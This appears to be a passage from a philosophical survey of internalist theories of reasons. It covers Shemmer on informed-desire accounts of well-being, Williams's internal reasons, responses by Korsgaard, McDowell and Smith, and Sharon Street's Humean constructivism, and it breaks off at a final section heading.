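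On the next reading, the informed self imagines that I know everything she knows, which removes the gap. I would then have an intelligible reason to stop wanting the lemonade. But I would also have become just like her, so whatever is good for her would be good for me. This would again imply that working on theorems is good for the labourer, and Shemmer rightly rejects this reading.

Shemmer describes a reading he calls the Disclosure Advice Model, in which the informed self assumes only that I know she wants me to have the desire. If I trust her, I may come to have it naturally. He rejects this version because it still gives the informed self no standard for deciding what to want for me.

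Shemmer's final reading of Railton's theory adds the condition that my informed self may want me to desire something only if she could reasonably think it rational for me to adopt that desire once I learn that she wants me to. This requires a justification that she could give to me or to someone I could trust. If the glass holds petrol, she can meet this condition, since tests could show what is in it and I would rather not die. Shemmer considers this reading the only coherent and determinate version of the theory.

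Shemmer then argues that it leaves out too much. Suppose chocolate is the only ice cream I have eaten, and my informed self tries vanilla and prefers it. He says she can't justify recommending it, because her experience isn't connected to anything I already want. If she says vanilla gives the same delight I once got from something else, nobody can check. Her preferences may also change as she has new experiences, so advice based on them would change too. She can give stable advice only by relying on my preferences, or those I should have, and on publicly available information about how to satisfy them.

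The ice cream example is less convincing than Shemmer thinks. Most people want to enjoy what they eat, and someone who has shared all my tastes until today is an excellent judge of what I would enjoy. Shemmer objects that a desire-based theory can't rely on pleasure, because it is supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are. But a person can want to enjoy his food just as he can want other things, and the theory can count that desire without defining his good as pleasure. People also don't usually demand proof that a friend's enjoyment feels like their own before they take the friend's recommendation.

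Another of Shemmer's cases is harder to answer. A man hates homosexuals, and the hatred reflects his deepest feelings, not just a false belief. His informed self has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a homosexual man, and now respects homosexuals and wants to move to San Francisco. The informed self thinks his prejudices used to hold back his happiness, and most readers will agree. But the actual man doesn't want this kind of happiness, and nothing in a message from his informed self would persuade him that the sender was sane. On Shemmer's final reading, the change would therefore not be good for him.

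Shemmer leaves us to choose between giving up the analysis and giving up the intuition. If we keep the analysis, a person's good is limited to what he desires now or has good reason to come to desire, given his stable desires and policies and information that others could in principle check. The man could then live among the people he hates, lose his hatred and be glad of it for the rest of his life, even though nothing about going was good for him when he set out.

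## Internal reasons and what deliberation can reach from existing motives

An ideal advisor may want things for a person that the person has no way of coming to want. In Shemmer's example, a man who hates homosexuals would think that his informed self had gone mad. Bernard Williams's theory starts instead from the motives a person already has. On this theory, a person's reasons for action depend on what he could come to want by thinking soundly from those motives. It is not a theory of what is good for him.

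In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams distinguished two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim implies that doing it would serve some motive of the person's. On the external interpretation, the claim can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams argued that only internal claims about reasons are ever true.

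### The motivational set

Williams used the term "motivational set" for everything in a person that can move them to act. He was willing to call its contents desires but thought the word might make people forget how varied they are. They include ways of evaluating things, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties, and projects the person is committed to. None of these need be selfish. A woman who hates hospitals can have a reason to visit an old friend in one, because she is loyal to him.

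He made four claims about internal reasons:

1. A person has no internal reason to do something if their motivational set contains nothing suitable.
2. False beliefs don't create internal reasons, as in the case of the gin drinker and the petrol.
3. People can believe they have internal reasons that they don't have, and can fail to know about ones they do have.
4. People can discover their internal reasons by deliberating.

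The third claim allows people to be wrong about their reasons even if nothing is objectively valuable. Someone can miss a reason because he doesn't know a fact or isn't aware of one of his own motives. But Williams didn't think that every hidden motive gives a reason. A man who unconsciously resents his dead father may keep losing the watch his father left him. The resentment helps explain why he loses the watch, but it gives him no reason to lose it, because losing it isn't a sensible response to the resentment.

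Williams also considered a man who needs medicine but has no interest in his health. If this indifference doesn't rest on a false belief, and no deliberation from his other motives would end it, then he has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams accepted this, but added that people seldom know that all these conditions hold. Those who insist that the man has a reason may be assuming that at some level he must want to be well, in which case they are making a claim about his internal reasons, and it might be true.

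### More than finding means

Williams thought that discovering what will cause a wanted result is not in itself practical reasoning. A woman who wants to be in Leeds by noon may know that a train, a coach and a taxi would all get her there. She reasons practically when she chooses the train because it is the most pleasant, or the coach because it is the cheapest, a choice that depends on what else she cares about.

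People can also look for ways to combine their aims. Someone who wants to raise children and to sail round the world may find that the two don't conflict if she sails first. When aims can't be combined, people can consider which matters more to them. Williams stressed that this doesn't require the aims to supply different amounts of a single thing, such as pleasure. Sartre's young man could decide that his mother matters more to him than his country without measuring them in a common unit.

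Sometimes a person wants something but doesn't yet know what would count as getting it. Williams's example is wanting an entertaining evening and having to decide what that would be. Buying a ticket is a means to seeing a play, but seeing the play would be the entertaining evening itself rather than a means to it. Many larger aims are just as vague. A man who wants to be a good father may take years to work out what that involves, and may end up wanting things he would never have thought of at the start.

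Imagination can change desires more radically. Williams held that someone may want a thing only because he hasn't imagined concretely enough what it would be like, and may stop wanting it once he does. A couple who dream of moving to a remote island might picture a week in February with the ferry cancelled and nobody else to talk to, and decide to stay in town. Imagining something in detail can also create a desire for it. Williams allowed that other people may prompt such thoughts through persuasion, whereas Brandt tried to keep their influence out of his procedure.

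So Williams's theory lets deliberation correct ends as well as means. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* (Lillehammer 2000) describes sound deliberation, on this theory, as filtering out some desires and generating others. Someone can lose a desire for something they wanted for its own sake, though Hubin thinks no reasoning can count against such a desire.

Williams left the limits of deliberation vague, writing that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He thought this vagueness was a merit, because ordinary claims about reasons are vague in the same way. But it limits what the theory can settle. If an hour of vivid description would persuade the couple to move to the island after all, it may be unclear whether they have discovered a reason to go or have just been talked into it.

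### The Wingraves' demand

In Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", all Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insist that he join the army too. But Owen hates everything about military life. Williams asks us to suppose that nothing in Owen's motivational set would lead him by deliberation to enlist, and that his family know this. They still say there is a reason for him to join, so they must mean it in the external sense.

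Williams argued against them roughly as follows.

1. If family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, then he could enlist for that reason, and it would help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally.
3. An external reason exists whether or not Owen has any motive to act on it, so its existence can't explain his enlisting. His coming to believe in it might.
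4. If he came to believe in it, he would acquire a new motive. To prove his family right, he must acquire the motive because he believes what they say, and must believe it because he is considering the matter correctly. Being carried away by a moving speech is not enough.
5. To consider the matter correctly is to deliberate rationally. So the family's claim implies that rational deliberation would make Owen want to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
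6. Deliberation has to start from existing motives. If it could lead Owen from his to the army, he would have had an internal reason to enlist all along. If it could not, the family's claim is false.

One might answer that rational people generally want to do whatever they have reason to do, so Owen would want to enlist as soon as he believed there was a reason to. Williams replied that this doesn't explain what Owen would be believing, or how it could be true. Finlay (2009) adds in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that Owen could use the same method to justify believing that anything at all was a reason.

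Williams thought the Wingraves could still call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, or say that life would be nicer if he felt differently. But if they no longer claim that his own motives could lead him to enlist, Williams thought it was "bluff" to suggest that he is being irrational. According to *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz, 2024), Miranda Fricker has developed Williams's suggestion that telling someone he has a reason can make it true that he has one. If Owen wants his family's respect, being told that he has a reason to enlist may give him the motive he lacked.

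### What reasoning can do by itself

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who draws on Kant, accepts that reasons must be able to motivate rational people. *Reason and Practical Regret* quotes her term for this condition, the "internalism requirement". But people are not always rational, so a consideration can be a reason for Owen even if it doesn't motivate him.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguishes the doubt that reason alone could ever move anyone to act from the doubt that reason has any principles of its own about what to do, beyond advice about satisfying desires. She argues that the first doubt always depends on the second. If there were a principle that everyone must follow in order to be rational, such as Kant's moral law, then anyone who reasoned properly would be able to act on it, and that ability would itself belong to their motivational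 set. The conclusion that deliberation can only develop the desires a person already has therefore assumes that there are no such principles.

Finlay reports that Williams later said he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard, and that he counted Kant among those who think all reasons are internal. If sound deliberation would lead everyone to the moral law, whatever motives they started with, then everyone has an internal reason to follow it. But Williams thought that nobody could assume, without an argument, that deliberation would lead everyone there.

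His own argument therefore shows only that Owen's reasons depend on what Owen could reach by deliberating, not that people with different motives will reach different conclusions. Anyone who thinks they will needs a separate reason to doubt that deliberation has Kantian principles. Denying objective value may not be enough, since Kantians derive these principles from what it is to act on reasons at all, not from the value of anything outside the person.

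### Coming to see a reason without deliberating

In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), John McDowell questions whether a person who comes to consider a matter correctly must get there by deliberating. He suggests that the person might come to see a reason through something more like conversion. Suppose a man hears only noise in string quartets. A friend keeps taking him to concerts, and one evening he hears what she has been hearing. He didn't reason his way there from his old tastes, but he will say the music was good all along and he had been missing it. Similarly, someone with a poor upbringing might lack the sensitivity to notice certain reasons, and no argument from his present motives would supply it.

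According to Finlay, Williams conceded in reply that he had been wrong to emphasize the word "irrational" so much. But he insisted that a claim about Owen's reasons should be about Owen in particular, and not just apply to him a general judgement about how people ought to be. McDowell's standard is what would move an ideally virtuous person, which may have nothing to do with Owen's actual character.

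Because McDowell still ties reasons to someone's possible motives, philosophers call his view externalist in some contexts and internalist in others, as *Reasons Internalism* (2017) points out. The label matters less than the condition under which the person would be moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns that some conditions make the connection between reasons and motivation trivial. For example, it is trivially true that a woman would be moved by a particular reason she has if she were moved by every reason she has.

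McDowell's reply doesn't much help someone who denies objective value. A charismatic sergeant might convert Owen to army life, and a week under bombardment might convert his father to pacifism. Each would say that he now saw things as they were. We can't call one change an insight and the other a corruption without a standard that doesn't depend on what either man ends up believing. The concertgoer's earlier motives can supply such a standard if he always wanted to enjoy music, but then Williams can say that he had an internal reason to keep going to concerts.

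### Smith's convergence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith gave a more demanding account of good deliberation. As Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values*, Smith held that a person's reasons depend on what a fully rational agent would want that person to do. A fully rational agent knows all the relevant facts, as in Williams's theory, but must also make her desires systematically justifiable.

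For example, a woman wants to help a neighbour's sick child and the victims of a flood, but doesn't care about a famine in another country. If she came to want help for anyone who is suffering, this wider desire would make sense of the two she started with. It would also lead her to care about the famine victims. Smith thought this kind of change is rational because it makes a person's desires more unified.

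Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, argues that rational deliberation doesn't require desires to form a system. Hills says Smith added this requirement to reach reasons that don't vary with what each person wants. Even if we accept the requirement, it may not produce such reasons. The woman could also make her desires more unified by deciding she cares only about people she knows and losing interest in the flood.

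Sobel (1999) quotes two further claims by Smith in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* The first is that claims about reasons can be true only if all fully rational people would converge in what they wanted. The second is that there are grounds for some confidence that they would. If they would not, Smith's theory becomes an error theory, on which claims about normative reasons are false.

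Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to bring people into agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this premise the "Historical Thesis" and examines whether it supports his conclusion. The premise is a weak basis for a prediction about all rational people. Almost everyone now condemns slavery, but wars, laws and economic changes helped bring that about, along with arguments. Even where argument persuaded people, they shared many human needs and feelings. Someone with quite different motives might have reasoned just as well and remained unmoved.

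Sobel concludes that Smith has not adequately justified either claim. They need separate support because the convergence requirement concerns what people commit themselves to when they use the word "reason", and past agreement is not evidence of that. A man can think that his love of the sea gives him a reason to live on the coast without supposing that every rational person would share it.

Smith's condition is also hard to meet, because it requires unanimity. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* defends Gilbert Harman's objection about a successful criminal. If even one such criminal could be fully rational and still not want to give up crime, Smith's condition for calling his crimes wrong would not be met.

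Lillehammer raises a different problem. In Smith's theory, everyone deliberates by the same rules and knows the same facts, so only their starting motives could lead them to different conclusions. If the rules are strict enough to guarantee agreement, those motives don't affect the outcome, and a person's reasons depend little on what he wants. Smith could say instead that people happen to start out with motives similar enough for them to agree. That would keep the connection with their actual desires, but everyone's reasons would then depend on no one's starting motives being too different.

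In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says his earlier book was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism, and looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) uses this idea to derive two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other.

### Who sets the standard of sound deliberation

Williams and Smith both need to distinguish sound deliberation from other ways of changing one's mind. Lillehammer asks whether that distinction depends on what the person wants, and argues that internalists, who think all reasons are internal, can't accept either answer.

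If the soundness of a method of deliberation depends on what the person wants, he might make a method sound just by adopting it. But he could adopt the rule of acting only on false beliefs. Nobody can follow that rule, because applying it requires true beliefs about which of one's beliefs are false. A method also isn't sound merely because it gets him what he wants, since he might get that by a lucky mistake.

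If the standard for deliberating correctly doesn't depend on what a person wants, it applies to him whatever his motives are. Deliberating is something people do, so Lillehammer infers that he has a reason to do it correctly regardless of his motives, which would be an external reason.

This inference is doubtful, because an internalist can define reasons in terms of sound deliberation without saying that everyone has a reason to deliberate soundly. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal but give nobody a reason to play, and Kolodny takes a similar view of the requirements of rationality. An internalist who takes this position must accept that someone who deliberates badly without hindering their own aims may not be ignoring any reason.

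Lillehammer's "bad deliberator" is a harder case for Williams. This man can't imagine how his actions affect other people. If he could, he would want to act differently, but he can't gain that ability through any deliberation he is now capable of, only through something like therapy. An internalist can still ask what he would want for himself if he could imagine those effects, and Lillehammer thinks this is the better version of the theory. But this version again relies on advice from an improved self, which raises the question of how far that self may differ from the man.

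### An explanation, a test or a way of understanding others

Williams said that the connection between reasons and explanation was the main ground for his view. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, argues that this connection can't support it. If a reason only has to be able to explain what a person does in some possible situation, the requirement rules out very little, since radical brain surgery might make a woman want to count blades of grass. If it has to be able to explain what she does after sound deliberation from her actual motives, the requirement is the same as Williams's conclusion, and he has given no argument for it.

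Finlay agrees that the usual versions of the argument are weak, but thinks readers have misunderstood it. On his reading, Williams was making a claim about what "reason" means. To believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would be motivated to act if you deliberated soundly. The fact that the glass contains gin is a reason for a woman to drink from it because it explains why she would want to if she had no false beliefs. An external reason would then have to explain Owen's motivation without referring to anything in his psychology, which no explanation of motivation could do.

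This gives Williams a much better argument, but it depends heavily on the definition, which Finlay himself doubts. Finlay suggests that a reason may explain why acting would be good in some respect, rather than why the person would act. Williams admitted that when the Wingraves speak of a reason for Owen to enlist, they almost certainly don't mean that deliberation would lead him to want to. He took this to be a problem for believers in external reasons, but it also counts against the idea that everyone who talks about reasons is talking about what deliberation would produce.

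Many philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, have instead read Williams's theory as a test for people to apply when deciding what to do. A woman wondering whether she had a reason to give to famine relief would look for a motive of her own that giving would serve. Queloz argues that Williams can't have meant this, because he criticized this habit of mind. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, so someone who gives because she likes to think of herself as generous is attending to the wrong thing. Williams called this "moral self-indulgence".

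Queloz proposes instead that a person's deliberation can express her motives without including them among its premises. The woman thinks that every human being deserves equal consideration and that people are starving. She would not find this a reason to give if she had no concern for equality, but she doesn't need to think about that concern. Queloz compares it to her eyes, which she needs in order to see but which don't appear in her field of vision. In other decisions, her motives belong among the premises. Whether she should take a beach holiday in Sardinia or go hiking in Austria may depend mostly on what she feels like doing.

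On this reading, Williams's thesis belongs to what he called the "ethnographic stance". An anthropologist can learn to think as the people she studies do, and to see what counts as a reason for them, without adopting their reasons. A good adviser does something similar when he says "If I were you" and means it. An adviser who wants to help Owen therefore has to find out what Owen cares about, while Owen can think about war without first examining his own concerns.

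Looking at themselves from outside in this way can also shake people's confidence. If the woman's reasons to help strangers depend on motives she might easily not have had, she may wonder why she should act on them. According to Queloz, Williams came to take this worry seriously, and answered it in his later work by asking what a way of reasoning does for the people who use it. People who value truth for its own sake may find that doing so serves other, more firmly held motives. This gives them grounds for confidence, though it wouldn't persuade every rational being. Other ways of reasoning may conflict badly with the rest of what people care about, which suggests giving them up. If the Wingraves examined their tradition like this, they might find that treating military honour as a reason works against their love for Owen.

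## Humean constructivism and what follows from a person's own values

Williams left it vague how far sound deliberation can take a person from his existing motives. The American philosopher Sharon Street also starts from what a person already cares about. But on her theory, which she calls Humean constructivism, a person's reasons are whatever follows from his values together with the facts, even if he never works it out. She set out the theory in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) and defended it against a rival inspired by Kant in "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012).

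### Starting from what someone values

Street thinks things are valuable because people value them, not the other way round. A person's practical standpoint is all of their values and judgements about reasons.

Valuing is more than simply wanting something, such as a doughnut. Street, in a passage quoted in Walden's *Practical Reason Not as Such* (2018), says that valuing often involves seeing one thing as counting in favour of another. For example, a woman remembers that a friend lent her a car two months ago and sees this as a reason to do the friend a favour now. Walden complains that Street doesn't say exactly which attitudes count as valuing, so the term could cover almost anything that influences what a person does.

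Earlier constructivists, such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, explained some moral truths as the results of a procedure, for example as the principles people would choose under fair conditions. They assumed that the people choosing had reasons to prefer some principles to others. Street wants to explain all reasons, including these. On her definition, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons.

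Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells her simplest illustration, in which one organism values only its survival and another values only its own death. Each comes across a poisonous plant without knowing it is poisonous. The first has a reason not to eat the plant, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither organism is right or wrong to value what it does, because it has no other value to test that one against. A human being has many values, so each can be tested against the rest and can fail.

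### What "follows" means

Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason (one that settles the matter) to get to Rome immediately. The course handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) reconstructs in four steps Street's argument from this judgement to a reason to fly.

1. If the woman knows that flying is the only way to get there in time, and has all this clearly in mind, she must judge that she has some reason to fly. If she says she has none at all, she isn't really judging that she has conclusive reason to go to Rome.
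2. If she doesn't know that flying is the only way, she still has a reason to fly by her own lights, because her judgement about Rome commits her to whatever means are necessary.
3. So the judgement that she has a reason to fly withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements.
4. So she has a reason to fly.

Street compares the first step to the fact that someone with no children is not a parent. A person who denies having any reason to take the means to an end does not value that end. They break no rule of valuing, just as a person breaks no rule by not having children. A second rule of the same kind is that nobody can judge, at the same time and in full awareness, that they have a reason to do something and that they have no reason to do it.

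These rules are compatible with weakness of will. A runner can judge that she has good reason to train and still stay in bed. Street can also use the rules to explain why anyone should be coherent, at least in these two respects, since someone who values anything already complies. Someone who stopped valuing anything would escape the rules but would then have no reasons at all. Neither rule obviously forbids the cyclic preferences that money pumps exploit.

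The handout objects to the fourth step. Suppose Tom judges that Beth has conclusive reason to get to Rome. It follows from Tom's standpoint that Beth has a reason to fly, just as the woman's reason followed from her own standpoint. But this plainly doesn't make it true that Beth has one. So the nature of judging can't by itself explain why a person's own standpoint should determine what reasons she has.

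This objection seems right. An error theorist can agree with Street that the woman is committed to thinking she has a reason to fly, but hold that this thought is false. Street therefore needs a separate argument that reasons consist in what follows from a person's standpoint.

### A bowl of chili

In another of Street's cases, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal allergy to peanuts and doesn't know that the chili contains them.

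Beth has to leave the chili alone to live a long life, so her second judgement implies that she has a reason not to eat it. She can have reasons on both sides, but she can't have conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it. Street says that the judgement that is more deeply Beth's takes priority. A judgement's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to everything else she values. Beth's plans for her work, her children and next summer all depend on her staying alive, and hardly anything depends on her eating the chili. Her judgement that she has conclusive reason to eat it is therefore false, given her own values and the fact that the chili contains peanuts.

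Beth makes the same kind of mistake as the man who took petrol for gin, and any of the earlier theories could correct it. In Street's other main case, which Greif quotes, Alex enjoys smoking and values his health, and he judges that the pleasure is worth the risk. He may know all the statistics. But he also thinks he has strong reasons to accomplish certain projects in his seventies, which will require good health. He is giving his future health too little weight, given how much those projects matter to him. Brandt would have asked whether Alex's desire to smoke would fade if he kept thinking about the facts, but on Street's theory Alex can be wrong even if it never would.

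When two of a person's values conflict and the answer is less clear, Street recommends looking first for an implicit judgement about how to trade one against the other, or for the value that affects more of the person's life, according to *constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010), a blog summary of her paper. If neither settles the matter, the person may face a real dilemma and have to choose for no reason. Street is reluctant to accept that this happens often, because many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance. Sartre's young man might discover, for example, that his aunt would gladly look after his mother.

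### Doing without a better self

Street's definition of constructivism mentions scrutiny but doesn't require anyone to carry it out. For example, if a woman values getting to Rome and flying is the only way, she already has a reason to fly, even if no one has worked this out. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) argues that philosophers were wrong to define constructivism by a procedure and proposes defining it by the practical standpoint instead.

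This avoids several problems with ideal advisors. Shemmer's labourer would love theorems if he were informed, but Street doesn't have to account for that, because her theory doesn't replace him with an informed version of himself. Facts matter only through the values he has now. There is also no danger that vivid information will disgust or corrupt him, as it might have corrupted Brandt's honest official.

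But the theory is less useful to people who don't know what something is like. If a woman who has never tasted pineapple values enjoying her food, and she would enjoy pineapple, then she has a reason to try it, because it would serve a general value she already has. Now suppose a month in a monastery would lead a busy man to value silence, which at present serves nothing he cares about. On Street's theory he has no reason to go, however glad he would be afterwards, whereas an ideal advisor who had experienced the silence might tell him to go.

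### Whether morality follows from every standpoint

Street calls her theory Humean because it does not guarantee that different people will have the same reasons. Kantian constructivists agree with her that value comes from valuing, but think that anyone who values anything at all is committed to morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they hold that moral obligations come from people's nature as rational agents and bind all rational beings.

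Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known argument for this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She began from the fact that people can reflect on their impulses. A tired man who wants a nap can ask whether his wish is a reason to take one. To answer, he has to appeal to some idea of who he is, such as a father or a night nurse. He can then ask why being a father should matter to him. Korsgaard thought this questioning ends at his humanity, since he needs an identity of this kind only because he is human and humans can't act without reasons. She concluded that if he takes anything to be a reason, he must value his own humanity. She argued that he must then value it in other people too.

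Street objects to the last question in this series, where Korsgaard has the man ask why he should take anything to be a reason. He can ask whether he has reason to nap, or to care about being a father, as long as he holds some of his other values fixed. But Laurence (2013), in *Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, reports that Street thinks the last question asks for reasons beyond the point where doing so makes sense. To ask it, the man must set aside all his values at once, which leaves him no standpoint from which any answer could be right or wrong. If so, valuing humanity can't be the answer.

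Street also imagines a species of social insect that has evolved reason. Its philosophers accept constructivism, and they joyfully and consistently affirm that only their queen has value. Such an insect could follow all of Korsgaard's reasoning about reflection and still care about its own life only because it is useful to the queen.

This is a strong reply to Korsgaard's argument, but it doesn't prove that no Kantian argument could succeed. Street seems to accept this. According to Laurence, she suggests that Humean constructivism, being a negative view, may have no defence except criticism of its more ambitious rivals. The burden of proof is still on the Kantian, because the two rules of valuing require a person to take the means to her ends and not to contradict herself, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive a duty to strangers from those rules.

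Street thinks most people have reasons to help strangers because they share a human nature and so have similar values. Maclure, who defends a version of her theory, wants its supporters to say more about how people's shared history shaped morality after evolution had produced its beginnings. Walden thinks both sides overlook habits of thought people absorb from their societies. Igor, for example, comes from a culture of honour and challenges a man to a duel for insulting him. At a museum, he joins the queue without thinking of walking past it. Walden argues that such habits are neither part of reason in general nor ordinary values, and that they too can help determine what a person has reason to do. This is easier to accept for queueing than for duels. If Igor would lose everything else he cares about by fighting, a Humean can say he has conclusive reason to ignore the insult, even if challenging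 the man comes naturally to him.

### Caligula and future Tuesdays

If morality doesn't follow from valuing as such, someone could value terrible things without making a mistake. Allan Gibbard (1999) imagined a Caligula who aims to make other people suffer as much as possible and whose values are perfectly coherent. On Street's theory, this Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people. Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. She thinks a theory of value has to deal with hypothetical cases too, so she doesn't dismiss these characters as unrealistic.

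Street's defence is that eccentrics seem mistaken mainly because people don't imagine them fully. In one of her cases, a woman values a trim figure above everything else, including her life. Street stipulates that the woman has every relevant fact right and holds no deeper values by which her aim would be stupid or unworthy. She suggests that, after long talks had established all this, one might tell the woman, "Go for it". Actual people with anorexia, by contrast, usually care about many things that the illness is destroying, and on Street's theory this gives them strong reasons to get well.

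Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the normal way except when it will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, knowing how much it will hurt. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of understanding him. If he starts to care at midnight, when Tuesday begins, he will regret the painful Tuesday operation he booked on Monday. His earlier and later selves then conflict, which makes him a poor example of a coherent person. If he remains indifferent all through Tuesday, he never regrets his choice. But it is then doubtful that he is in agony as other people know it, since much of what makes agony terrible is how much one minds it.

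The defence is less convincing for Caligula, because his victims suffer just as much however fully we imagine him. Street can still say that other people have conclusive reasons to lock him up, since their reasons depend on their values and not on his. They can truthfully call him cruel and dangerous, but they can't truthfully say that he is overlooking a reason of his own, just as the Wingraves, on Williams's view, could call Owen selfish but not irrational. Anyone who is sure that Caligula is mistaken about his reasons has grounds for rejecting Street's theory. Someone who has already given up objective value should be less sure, because it is hard to say what Caligula could be mistaken about.

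### Soup or salad

Street's theory also has a problem with people who are much less coherent than Caligula. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a customer in a café that offers soup and salad. She judges that she ought to have something for lunch. She also judges that, all things considered, she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and that she ought to choose the salad over the soup. She holds these two judgements at once, rather than hesitating between them, and she knows she can't have both dishes.

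By Street's rules, someone who knowingly contradicts herself like this makes neither judgement, so neither can give her a reason. She then seems to have no reason to order the soup or the salad, but surely she has some reason to order each, since both are nice, filling and cheap.

The rule that worked for Beth doesn't work here, because the customer holds both judgements weakly and neither is central to her values. Her judgement about lunch also gives her no reason to choose the soup in particular. It gives her reasons to take the necessary means to lunch, and the soup isn't necessary, because she could have the salad.

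Street could add a rule that people have a reason to take any means sufficient for their ends. But dying would end hunger, and most people firmly judge that hunger gives them no reason to die. The rule would override this deeply held judgement for the sake of a trivial one. Street could exempt means that people judge they have no reason to take, but the paper argues that the same exemption should then apply to necessary means. The woman who doesn't know that she has to fly to Rome might well think she has no reason to board a plane, and so she would lose her reason to go to Rome.

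The paper also denies that Street can defend this result the way she defends her eccentrics. The customer who leaves without lunch is confused and needs help, so it would be silly to tell her "Go for it."

This problem is less serious than it seems, however. The paper allows that Street's view can give the customer a reason to have either the soup or the salad, since she must have one or the other to have lunch. That reason is nearly all she needs, because she can pick one of the two at random and will have done what she had reason to do. The case also depends on her not treating taste or price as a reason to order anything. Most people do, and they can do so even if they are confused about which dish to order.

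The same goes for cases where more is at stake. If Sartre's young man judged both that he must stay and that he must go, it would be absurd to tell him that he had no reason to do either. He also judges that his mother needs him and that his country needs him, and these judgements don't contradict each other. They can stand even if the first two cancel out, which leaves him with a reason on each side and a dilemma. This kind of indeterminacy comes from conflict within his present values, and would remain even if there were only one ideal self he could become.

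### Which values take priority

Street says that her theory relies only on what valuing is and doesn't assume that anything in particular matters. Greif doubts this, because the theory also has to say which values take priority. Joe, for example, values both his long-term health and smoking. He will conclude that he should give up smoking if he starts from his health, and that he should give up on his health if he starts from smoking. Street tells him to start from the value he holds more strongly. But he may be foolish to start from the weaker one and still be valuing something, so the rule about strength can't be part of what valuing is.

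It is also unclear how to measure strength when one value conflicts with several. Greif imagines a woman who hides that she is a lesbian. Her sexuality matters more to her than any one of her religion, her fear of rejection and her moral disapproval of homosexuality, but together these might outweigh it. The concept of valuing doesn't determine how to add them up.

*Applications in Metaethics* quotes Street's answer to the charge that she relies on an unstated norm. Street argues that Beth's deepest values take priority because the question is about Beth's reasons alone, and Beth is "to be identified with" what she values most strongly and centrally. The handout replies that tying a person's reasons to her identity in this way is a further normative claim.

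The critics seem right that the rule is a norm. It is a minimal one, since it favours Caligula's deepest values as readily as Beth's and doesn't say that health or kindness matters. But it can still give the wrong answer by a person's own standards. If fear makes the woman's religion feel so important, she may not regard it as more deeply hers. Street could let the woman's own judgements about priority decide, and accept that there is no answer where she has none. Greif thinks this would leave most people without any reasons, because they rarely consider the order in which to take their values. That seems exaggerated. Most people have some idea of what matters more to them, and a person who can't rank her faith against her love life still has reasons that don't depend on that ranking, such as a reason to catch the last train home.

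Scanlon has a different doubt about constructing all reasons at once. As Laurence explains, Scanlon thinks people can justify many judgements about reasons only by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. He thinks this works only if some of the starting judgements are already sound, so it can't be what makes judgements sound. Street requires only that the starting judgements belong to the person, not that they be sound. But someone who shares Scanlon's view will think that fitting together a set of bad judgements justifies none of them.

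### Relativism

Greif also argues that Street's theory is just a familiar kind of relativism. On this theory, people have different reasons because they have different standpoints, and any reasons everyone shares are shared by accident. Anyone who asks whether it is wrong to torture children for fun must also ask, at least implicitly, from whose standpoint.

Street avoids one kind of relativism, on which the truth of a claim about reasons depends on the speaker's standpoint. Suppose Ann says that Alex has conclusive reason to stop smoking and Ben says that he doesn't. If the truth of each claim depended on the speaker's standpoint, both could be right. On Street's view it depends on Alex's standpoint, so at least one of them is wrong, and Alex may be wrong about his reasons too. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still needs to explain what sentences about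 reasons mean, which Schwartz and Velasco (2019) try to do. But the objection that her view makes morality relative is fair. It should trouble people who hoped to keep a single morality for everyone more than those who only want to know whether a person can be wrong about her own reasons.

A more awkward version of the charge is that Humean constructivism undermines itself. If the theory is a judgement about reasons, it is true only relative to a standpoint, and believers in objective value can say it is false relative to theirs. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo examines Street's answer that the theory follows from every standpoint.

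That answer depends on Street's evolutionary argument against objective value. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If it did so independently of objective values, most of people's judgements about value are probably false, which she thinks nobody can seriously accept. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could detect objective values. Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation that judgements such as "I should look after my children" led people to behave in ways that helped them reproduce.

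Guardo points out that Street's argument assumes norms about what to believe, including a preference for simple and powerful scientific explanations. Street thinks that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint, so someone with strange enough standards of evidence could have no reason to accept her argument. Guardo concludes that her theory doesn't follow from every possible standpoint. He doesn't think this matters much, because the actual philosophers who believe in objective value accept the norms her argument assumes.

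### Changing one's values or betraying them

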